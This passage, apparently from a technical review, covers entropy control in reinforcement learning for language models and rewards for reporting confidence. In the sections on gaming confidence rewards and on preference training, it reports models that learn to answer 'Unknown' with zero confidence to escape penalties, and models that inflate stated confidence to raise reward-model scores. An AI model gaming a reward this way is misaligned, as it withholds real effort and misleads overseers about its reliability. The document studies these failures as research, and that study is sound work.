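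The oldest remedy adds an entropy bonus, λH, to the objective, the same term as the entropy penalty in supervised training. However, λ is hard to choose. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math with several values of λ. The average score on seven maths tests was 51.6 without a bonus, 51.7 at λ = 0.01, 51.1 at 0.03 and 47.2 at 0.05.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) adds that the effect of a given weight also depends heavily on the training data. Its solution is to set a minimum entropy δ and let the weight adjust itself. At step k, in the form that Jin and colleagues give, the weight α is

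- αₖ = cₖ if Hₖ < δ, and 0 otherwise
- cₖ₊₁ = cₖ + β if Hₖ < δ, and cₖ − β otherwise

Suppose the minimum entropy δ is 0.2, β is 0.001 and c starts at 0.003. If entropy over three steps is 0.18, 0.19 and 0.21, the bonus has weights of 0.003, 0.004 and 0, and c ends at 0.004. The correction therefore gets stronger the longer entropy stays below the minimum.

The rule as written has a flaw, because c can become negative after entropy has stayed above the minimum, δ, for a long time. If entropy then dropped too low, the bonus would push it lower still, so a working implementation has to stop c at zero. The rule also does nothing to lower entropy when it is above δ. When Jin and colleagues used the rule, entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around δ.

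### Clip-Higher

Ordinary clipping restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 stops receiving reinforcement at 0.012, but one with a probability of 0.9 is never clipped this way because it would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University pointed this out in *DAPO* (2025), their open training system, and raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability, a change they call Clip-Higher. The rare token can now reach 0.0128, and these larger increases accumulate over many batches.

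Clip-Higher stopped entropy from collapsing in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The full DAPO method, which includes Clip-Higher, raised the model's AIME score from 30 to 50, but Clip-Higher accounts for only 2 of those 20 points in the order the researchers added the components. The largest gain, 8 points, came from discarding questions whose responses were all right or all wrong.

The lower limit has the opposite effect on entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed each limit in turn. Entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one, because training could then push the probabilities of unlikely tokens closer to zero. Jin and colleagues found the same when they moved the limits by smaller amounts.

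Clipping can only take effect after the first update on a batch, because the ratio is exactly 1 until then. More updates per batch therefore strengthen its effect. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, extra updates made entropy fall faster under the usual limits and rise faster under Clip-Higher.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues intervene on individual tokens instead. They score each token in a batch by its contribution to the covariance:

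(ln p − average ln p) × (advantage − average advantage)

Clip-Cov then picks a few tokens at random from those with high scores and removes them from the update. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the original settings as scores between 1 and 5 and 0.02% of tokens. KL-Cov keeps the tokens with the highest scores in the update, but adds a penalty for moving away from the old distribution. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) also uses 0.02% of tokens for KL-Cov.

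In verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their training code, Cui and colleagues report these average scores on seven maths tests:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

They describe the gains as covering every benchmark, but Clip-Cov scored slightly below GRPO on the AMC competition problems with both models.

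Clip-Cov may not remove the tokens that, in theory, cause entropy to fall. Suppose the average surprisal is 0.37 nats, about the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, and the average advantage is zero. A near-certain token's log probability is then at most 0.37 above the average. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight responses is 2.65, which occurs when only one is right. The token's score is therefore at most 0.37 × 2.65 = 0.98, just too low for Clip-Cov to select it. But a token with a probability of 0.05 in a wrong response with an advantage of −0.58 scores about 1.5. Under these conditions, Clip-Cov protects rare tokens in wrong responses but doesn't affect near-certain tokens in correct ones. This still helps maintain entropy, because training would otherwise make those rare tokens rarer.

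Jin and colleagues tried a cruder method, which removes a small random set of tokens from successful responses. It kept entropy lower than Clip-Cov did, but average accuracy on five maths tests was almost the same (44.9% against 45.0%), so choosing the tokens carefully may matter less than it seems.

### Four kinds of update

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, argue that most of these controls act on only part of the problem. They derive an estimate of how one token changes the entropy at its own position. Apart from clipping and the size of the advantage, the effect depends on

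−p(1 − p)(ln p + H)

For a token with an above-average probability, whose surprisal is below the entropy, this expression is negative. For an unlikely token it is positive. Multiplying by the advantage gives four cases:

| | In a right response | In a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Likely tokens make up most of any sampled text, so the effects in the top row outweigh the others. This explains why training only on correct responses collapsed entropy, while training only on incorrect ones kept it high, in experiments by both Hao and colleagues and Jin and colleagues.

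The table also shows what each method leaves out. Clip-Higher lets unlikely tokens in correct responses gain more probability, but does nothing about likely tokens in the same responses, which cause most of the fall in entropy. Other methods try to encourage exploration by giving larger advantages to tokens at high-entropy positions. Hao and colleagues show that this amplifies whatever change in entropy is already under way, so if entropy is falling, it falls faster.

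They criticize the covariance estimate most strongly, because it assumes that all questions in a batch have the same entropy. Across three models, its rank correlation with the measured changes at individual tokens was between 0.04 and 0.08, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for their own estimate. Cui and colleagues had reported an excellent match, but for the average entropy over a batch. Both findings can hold, since the covariance estimate may predict the overall trend well and still be nearly useless for choosing tokens, which is how Clip-Cov and KL-Cov use it. The newer estimate isn't precise either, as its ordinary correlation with the measured changes is only about 0.4.

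Hao and colleagues use their estimate in a method called STEER, which gives less weight to tokens with a large predicted effect on entropy. They report that it beats the earlier methods on six maths and three coding tests.

### When preventing collapse causes an explosion

Preventing entropy from falling can make it rise too high. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with DAPO. DAPO's Clip-Higher kept entropy from collapsing, but entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. After step 100 it remained high and unstable, and accuracy stopped improving.

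The variety wasn't useful either. Early in training, the high-entropy positions often held words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which tend to come before a second look at the problem. By step 80, formulaic words such as "so" and "let" had replaced them.

Wu and colleagues traced most of the growth in entropy to wrong responses. When training penalises a likely token, its probability shifts to other tokens, whether they are good alternatives or nonsense. On a hard question, most of the sampled responses are wrong, so the model receives many of these penalties and few correct examples to learn from.

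Lowering the upper clipping limit didn't remove the late plateau. The AIME score was 32.3% with the usual limit of 1.2, 40.6% at 1.26 and 39.7% at 1.28. Raising the limit much further lowers scores. Wang and colleagues set it to 1.4 and 1.5 and averaged 47.3 and 46.7 on their seven tests, compared with 51.6 for plain GRPO.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes five versions of a training run for a search agent on one or a few graphics processors. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the second and third. Clip-Higher alone was not enough in the fourth. With Clip-Cov in the fifth, the swings in entropy shrank over time. The record is useful for seeing what can go wrong, but it covers only one agent and doesn't isolate the effect of each change.

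Clip-Cov failed in another set of logged runs, reported in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026). A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 60.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, at step 3,600. At step 4,000 it scored 0.2%, and it never recovered. Responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave an answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every response was wrong, most advantages were zero, so most updates had no reward signal and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on.

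### Quantile Advantage Estimation

Wu and colleagues control entropy from both sides by changing one number in GRPO, the baseline that it subtracts from each reward. In place of the average, they use a quantile of the group's rewards. The K-quantile is the smallest reward such that at least a share K of the group scored no higher. Since rewards are 0 or 1, the quantile is also 0 or 1:

- If the share of right responses is at most 1 − K, the baseline is 0. Right responses get a positive advantage and wrong ones get none.
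- If the share is above 1 − K, the baseline is 1. Wrong responses get a negative advantage and right ones get none.

The default K is 0.4, so the switch comes at 60% right. These are the advantages for a group of eight:

| Right responses | GRPO: right | GRPO: wrong | Quantile: right | Quantile: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +2.31 | 0 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0 | −3.02 |

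When two of eight responses are right, the model learns only from those two, and the six failures no longer spread its probability across other responses. When seven are right, it learns only from the one failure, and the successes no longer make it more confident in what it already does reliably. In Wu and colleagues' runs, about 80% of all responses had an advantage of zero.

One response can switch a question between the two cases, since four correct responses out of eight put it in the first and five put it in the second. If the model's true success rate on a question is 60%, chance will put that question in the first case about 41% of the time.

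Wu and colleagues use the covariance formula to prove that the change in entropy from a single update increases with the baseline. Among baselines between 0 and 1, 0 therefore gives the lowest change and 1 the highest. On hard questions the method adds as little entropy as possible, and on easy ones it removes as little as possible. The proof treats a whole response as one action and assumes 0-or-1 rewards, a softmax policy that isn't uniform, and an update small enough for a first-order approximation.

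This is weaker than the paper's labels "explosion-proof" and "collapse-proof" suggest, because it only compares the quantile baseline with other baselines. In the example with two correct methods, the success rate is 80%, so the quantile baseline is 1. The formula then predicts that entropy still falls, by 0.026 nats, compared with 0.047 for the average baseline and 0.132 for a baseline of 0. The quantile approach never measures entropy, and the proof doesn't establish an upper or lower limit on it. The quantile baseline does treat the second correct method more fairly, as that method's probability now rises from 0.200 to about 0.208.

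The new baseline raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model with Clip-Higher from 39.7% to 48.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 32.7% to 34.9% on the 2025 AIME. Each test has 30 problems, so the larger gain is between two and three problems. The chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts hardly changed on the 2024 test (71.2% to 71.6%), so the model mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve. When Wu and colleagues combined the baseline with KL-Cov, accuracy on the 2024 test fell from 44.9% to 44.7%.

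The method still requires choosing K, and Wu and colleagues recommend 0.4 when the original run has high entropy and 0.6 when it has low entropy. At 0.8, entropy rose and training became volatile, while at 0.2, entropy stayed low and accuracy gained little. Ablations also support the view that entropy can be either too high or too low. With the upper clipping limit at 1.28, ignoring failures on hard questions produced nearly all of the benefit, while at 1.2, ignoring successes on easy questions mattered more.

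### SCOPE-RL and other ways to steer towards a target

SCOPE-RL, the method from Wang and colleagues, does measure entropy and steers it towards a target H₀. It leaves GRPO as it is and adds a few extra responses to each batch:

1. Measure the model's current entropy H.
2. Set a temperature T = 1 + H₀ − H, but keep it between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. Sample extra responses at that temperature, equal to about 1.6% of the batch.
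4. Discard the wrong ones and reinforce the right ones.

If the target is 0.5 and entropy has fallen to 0.35, the temperature is 1.15. At an entropy of 0.05 the formula gives 1.45, which the limit cuts to 1.2. If entropy has risen to 0.6, the temperature is 0.9.

Sampling at a higher temperature slows the loss of entropy because less common correct responses make up a larger share of the correct samples. In the example with two correct methods, the second accounts for 25% of correct responses at temperature 1 and 29% at 1.2. Reinforcing the responses sampled at 1.2 therefore gives the rarer method more support. By the covariance formula, entropy then falls by 0.035 nats instead of 0.047.

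Wang and colleagues prove that whenever updates on correct responses are lowering entropy, raising the temperature slightly above 1 makes it fall less. The proof assumes a simplified model with one decision, independent logits and very small steps, and it doesn't cover cases where entropy is rising. The evidence that the method can hold entropy at a target is therefore experimental.

In SCOPE-RL's ablations, entropy collapsed to 0.018 without the temperature adjustment. It also collapsed when the extra set included some wrong responses, but climbed above 7 when the set contained only wrong responses. Statisticians normally reweight samples from an altered distribution to correct for bias, but doing so here eliminated the control over entropy. SCOPE-RL depends on that bias, which is a reason to keep the extra set small.

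These are the average scores on seven maths tests:

| Model | GRPO | Best other method | SCOPE-RL | Gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.60 | 53.21 | 54.84 | +3.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.71 | 48.64 | 49.81 | +2.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.77 | 68.40 | 69.73 | +1.96 |

The gain over the best competing method is smaller, between 1.2 and 1.6 points.

Wang and colleagues used their method to hold entropy at different levels and compare the results. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, targets of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00 gave average scores of 53.0, 54.8, 53.5 and 53.1, so more entropy helped only up to a point. The lead for 0.50 is modest and depends largely on one small test, the 2025 AIME, where it scored 18.9 and the other targets scored 11.3 to 15.6. Without that test, the averages are 60.0, 60.8, 59.9 and 59.4, and 0.50 leads by less than a point. The evidence that any controlled level of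 entropy is better than a collapse is stronger than the evidence for 0.50 in particular.

Chen and colleagues' oscillating scheme moves entropy back and forth between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is 20% of the starting entropy, and the ceiling falls from the starting entropy to the floor by the end of training. If entropy starts at 0.5, for example, the range is 0.1 to 0.5 at first and 0.1 to 0.3 halfway through. When entropy reaches the floor, the trainer loosens the upper clipping limit for unlikely tokens, which raises entropy. It keeps this setting until entropy passes the ceiling, then changes the lower clipping limit to bring entropy down until it reaches the floor again.

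### How much entropy helps

Jin and colleagues compared many of these controls on the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives average results on five maths tests. "One answer" is the average accuracy of single responses, and "Any of 64" is the share of problems with at least one right answer in 64 attempts.

| Training method | Entropy | One answer | Any of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
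| Larger advantages at high-entropy positions | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Adaptive bonus, minimum at starting entropy | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Wrong responses only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Entropy differs by a factor of 50 between these runs, but single-answer accuracy stays within three points and follows no clear pattern. The two runs with collapsed entropy are among the most accurate but do worst in the last column, so entropy control seems to preserve the range of problems a model can solve in many attempts. Wang and colleagues found a larger difference with 1,024 attempts on the 2024 AIME. Qwen2.5-7B solved 80.0% of the problems before training, 73.3% after GRPO and 86.7% after SCOPE-RL.

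*Not All Entropy Is Equal* reaches a similar conclusion with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training and still scored 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500. How the methods ranked also depended on model size and the measure of success.

The right amount of entropy also varies by task. Jin and colleagues trained only on maths and computed rank correlations between a model's entropy and its performance on each test. For single answers, the correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and +0.63 on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. For the maths tests, it was between −0.15 and +0.42. GRPO scored 12.4% on LiveCodeBench, while Clip-Higher, which is designed to keep entropy higher, scored only 5.9%. A developer who tunes an entropy target on maths problems could therefore make the model worse at other tasks.

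Controlling entropy may have a longer-term benefit that isn't visible after one round of training. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) find that many standard objectives inherently reduce entropy, and that even numerical precision affects how fast it falls. They control entropy by adjusting the advantages or the clipping limits, and report that the resulting models remain easier to train on new tasks.

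### Collapse and overconfidence

Entropy during training is related to calibration afterwards, though the two are distinct. Jin and colleagues compared the average log probability per token of right and wrong responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to its right responses. After GRPO, it gave higher probabilities than before to both kinds, but the gap between them had narrowed, so its confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right.

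The researchers then varied the weight of a fixed entropy bonus. A weight of −0.001, which rewards low entropy, made the overconfidence worse than under plain GRPO. Weights of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced it, 0.002 more so. Entropy increased with the weight. Because the researchers set the weight themselves, this is better evidence of a causal link between entropy and overconfidence than a correlation across unrelated models.

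Part of the result is true by definition, since raising entropy lowers the average log probability of the model's own samples. The narrowing gap is more informative because it doesn't follow from the definition. But it measures how well confidence separates right from wrong responses, which is different from calibration, and Jin and colleagues didn't report an ECE or a Brier score for this comparison.

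Rewarding only correctness also encourages overconfidence. Suppose that for a certain type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model can't distinguish the two cases. If it samples A and B in those proportions, it is calibrated and its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always answers A, its average reward is 0.60. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

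A minimum entropy doesn't reliably prevent this. These methods average entropy over all the tokens in a response, and most of those tokens are reasoning or phrasing rather than the final answer. A model can meet the minimum by varying its phrasing while giving the same final answer every time, which leaves its semantic entropy at zero. The model's confidence will track its accuracy only if the reward scores that confidence as well as the answer.

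## Rewarding a model for reporting its confidence accurately

A developer can make the reward depend on confidence by asking the model to end each response with its confidence, as a number between 0 and 1, and scoring that number along with the answer. The model should score best when it reports its actual confidence, and it should not gain by giving up on hard questions. Several rewards that researchers have tried fail one of these requirements.

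### Why a right-or-wrong reward pays for guessing

Under the usual RLVR reward, a model with a 10% chance of guessing the date of a battle correctly gets an average reward of 0.1 for guessing and 0 for answering "I don't know". Training therefore favours guessing, and the model isn't penalised for presenting the guess as certain.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that guessing is the best strategy under any score of this kind, however unsure the model is. Pretraining leaves many facts that a model can only guess. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

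Their remedy is to state the cost of a mistake in the prompt. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold. A model with success probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive only when p is above t. With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and should answer, while one that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should abstain.

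### The RLCR reward

An abstention shows only that the model's confidence is below the threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to state the confidence itself. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and a confidence q. The reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

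reward = o − (q − o)²

where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows both incentives. The best confidence to state is q = p, because any other value lowers the score by (q − p)². The model then scores p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right.

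In the previous section's example, answer A was right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Giving A with a confidence of 0.6 earns an average reward of 0.36, and giving B with a confidence of 0.4 earns 0.16. Giving A with a confidence of 1 earns 0.20.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, connect this reward to the threshold scheme. A stated confidence of q can be treated as a decision to answer at every threshold below q and abstain at every threshold above it. They prove that a weighted sum of the scores over all thresholds rewards both accurate confidence and good answers, as long as every weight is positive. When the weight at threshold t is 2(1 − t), the sum is the RLCR reward.

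### How a model can game a confidence reward

A proper scoring rule favours accurate confidence in whatever answer the model gives, whether or not the answer is good. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that states the true probability p that its answer is right loses p(1 − p) on average. It loses 0.24 when p is 60%, but nothing if it writes an answer that is certainly wrong and states a confidence of zero. RLCR avoids this by adding one point for a right answer, which makes the average reward p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p.

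That balance depends on the weight of the penalty. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward for honesty is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so a model that is 40% sure does better by giving up.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it fails here with the same weight as the correctness reward. It pays ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so with 1 added for a right answer, honesty earns

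p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At a success probability of p = 0.5, the expected reward is −0.19. A model that gives up, by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, gets ln 1 = 0. Giving up therefore earns a higher expected reward whenever the success probability is below about 0.65. Reducing the weight on the logarithmic score lowers this threshold but never removes it, because the penalty for a confident mistake is unbounded. With a weight of about 0.19, giving up is still better when the success probability is below 1.3%. Damani and colleagues show that a proper scoring rule works if its penalties are bounded and the reward for correctness is large enough to outweigh them.

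Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn these tricks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each reward and measured its accuracy. These are the results for questions of medium difficulty in three datasets:

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA, some sources removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 75.5% | 39.4% | 42.5% |
| RLCR | 74.8% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| RLCR with double Brier penalty | 75.2% | 0.0% | 23.2% |
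| Correctness plus log score | 69.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Correctness plus log score, weight 0.19 | 74.3% | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the models had learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On HotpotQA, the relative loss was largest for the hardest questions, as the theory predicts. But models don't always learn to do this. On the hardest BigMath problems, accuracy was 31.9% with the double Brier penalty and 32.3% with a reward for correctness alone, although the average success rate was well below the break-even point of 50%.

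### Results of RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA and 15,000 maths problems. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs and ignore several irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of these questions, so that the text often lacked the answer. They also tested each model on five or six datasets outside its training domain.

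| Training data | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | The same, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | Base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
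| Maths | Right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths | The same, plus a separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The separate classifier is a 7-billion-parameter model that reads the question and solution and estimates the chance that the solution is right. RLCR matched or beat the classifier's calibration without a second model.

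A model that claimed 100% confidence every time and was right 63.0% of the time would have an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had these values on HotpotQA, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence in almost every answer.

Most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip its analysis of uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the other model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

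An ECE of 0.21 in other domains is still poor, and the remaining error is mostly overconfidence. If a question has one right answer, the confidences a model states for different answers shouldn't add up to more than 1. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 in other domains, where the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

Adding a short round of supervised training before RLCR lowered the maths model's ECE in other domains from 0.25 to 0.18. It also lowered accuracy there from 50.9% to 43.8%, perhaps because the model forgot some of what it knew. The supervised training used 500 examples with uncertainty analyses by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

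### Confidence in preference training

RLCR requires knowing whether each answer is right. Chat models also learn from human preferences, using scores from a reward model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm then trains the chat model to produce responses that score highly.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models give higher rewards to confident responses regardless of quality. They took pairs of responses from a standard test, one that people had chosen and one they had rejected, and appended random confidence scores from 0 to 10. When two copies of the same response had different confidence scores, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even if people had rejected that response. A chat model can therefore raise its reward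 just by claiming more confidence.

They proposed two corrections. PPO-M retrains the reward model on responses with high and low confidence scores, using the loss

−ln σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − ln σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

where R is the reward model's score and σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. This loss teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones.

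PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence s from the response, scores the rest, and adjusts that score r:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

The average is a running average of past scores, and the stated confidence, s, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the average is 0.4. A response that scores 1.0 gets a reward of 1.48 if s is 0.9, but 0.52 if s is 0.1. A response that scores 0 gets −0.32 if s is 0.9 and +0.32 if s is 0.1.

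PPO-C's adjustment is not a proper scoring rule. The reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best confidence to report is always 0 or 1, depending on whether the model expects to score below or above average. PPO-M's loss also only trains one confidence level to be preferred over another, and nothing in it makes 70% confidence correspond to 70% accuracy.

Both methods still reduced calibration error. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.173 after standard PPO, 0.121 after PPO-M and 0.046 after PPO-C. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 77%. But the AUROC was 0.58, 0.56 and 0.58 respectively, so stated confidence did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both methods seem to have worked mostly by lowering stated confidence overall.

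### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

In tests by Damani and colleagues, RLCR reduced accuracy by less than a point on the domains used for training. Other researchers found larger losses in 2026 and disagreed about the cause.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that training a model for accuracy conflicts with training it for calibration. They assume that a model tends to be more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes the right responses more likely, which raises average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, calibration requires lowering its confidence, so the update for accuracy points away from the update for calibration.

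However, their proof holds accuracy fixed when deriving the update that improves calibration. Raising an overconfident model's accuracy also narrows the gap between its confidence and accuracy, so if accuracy can change and the calibration error is the squared gap, the accuracy and calibration updates never conflict for such a model. The proof also doesn't describe RLCR's reward. A model that always states 90% confidence gets a Brier penalty of 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, so both the correctness reward and the Brier penalty favour the right answer.

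A simpler reason to separate the two goals is that GRPO applies one advantage to every token in a response. Suppose all eight responses to a question are right but state different confidences. In that case, a right-or-wrong reward has no effect on training, but RLCR reinforces every token in the more confident responses, including reasoning that was no better than in the others.

The remedy from Ma and colleagues, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), prevents this by giving the reasoning and the confidence separate advantages. The reasoning tokens depend only on whether the answer is right. The confidence tokens earn

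−|stated confidence − target|

where the target mixes the response's own correctness with the share of right answers in its group. If five of eight responses are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.81 for a right response and 0.31 for a wrong one.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and averaged the results over five tests:

| Method | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
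|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate updates | Stated | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The last row is good evidence that separate updates help. The table is weaker evidence that RLCR lowers accuracy, because RLCR was only 0.9 points behind the GRPO model when that model also had to state its confidence. RLCR did better on three of the five tests and worse on the two hardest, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, by 7.2 and 4.2 points. The gap was larger than 0.9 points in programming, where RLCR scored 26.7% on a version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 32.0% for GRPO and 31.4% for DCPO.

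RLCR's reward may explain why performance on hard problems suffers. A model that accurately reports its probability p of answering correctly receives an expected reward of p². Raising p from 10% to 20% therefore adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A right-or-wrong reward adds 0.10 in both cases. RLCR thus gives less credit for progress on hard questions than on easy ones, although GRPO may offset some of this when it rescales the rewards within each group.

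In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) attribute poor calibration to how GRPO assigns advantages. GRPO gives every right response to a question the same advantage, however probable the response already is under the model. They show that this in effect maximises the average difference in log probability between right and wrong responses. Training can increase that average by widening the difference in pairs where the right response is already more probable, while some wrong responses stay more probable than right ones.

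Their method, CAPO, bases the advantage on these comparisons. It compares the average log probability per token of each right response with that of each wrong one, and gives a pair the weight

1 / (1 + exp(gap / τ))

The gap is the correct response's value minus the wrong one's, and τ is a constant of about 0.5. A wrongly ordered pair with a gap of −0.3 gets a weight of 0.65, while a correctly ordered pair with a gap of +0.3 gets 0.35. CAPO also ignores correct responses to which the base model gives a very low probability, since they may be lucky guesses. It ignores wrong responses with a very high probability too, since they may contain only a small mistake. Without this filter, entropy gradually rose and accuracy stalled.

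On the 2025 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.79 when trained with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.78 and 0.63. CAPO's accuracy over six maths tests was similar to GRPO's or better. This shows that a model can become both more accurate and better at ranking its own answers. It is not direct evidence about RLCR, because CAPO trains token probabilities rather than stated confidence, and the AUROC measures only ranking.

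Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, think the trouble is that earlier rewards ignore the reliability of the reasoning. Their model states one confidence for its reasoning, r, and another for its answer, a. Training starts from the RLCR reward for a and subtracts

- λ₁(a − r)² if the answer is right
- λ₂r² if the answer is wrong

The first penalty discourages high confidence in an answer when the model has doubts about the reasoning behind it. The second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a mistake. Nobody checks the reasoning itself during training. After training on maths, the average results were:

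| Model | Reward | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right-or-wrong | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Right-or-wrong | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
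| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

In an ablation with the Qwen model, the second penalty alone gave an ECE of 0.15 in other domains, compared with 0.21 for the first alone, so the second provided all of the improvement in calibration. This is odd because the second penalty alone doesn't involve the answer's confidence, and the model can avoid it by always stating zero confidence in its reasoning. The two confidence values probably move together during training.

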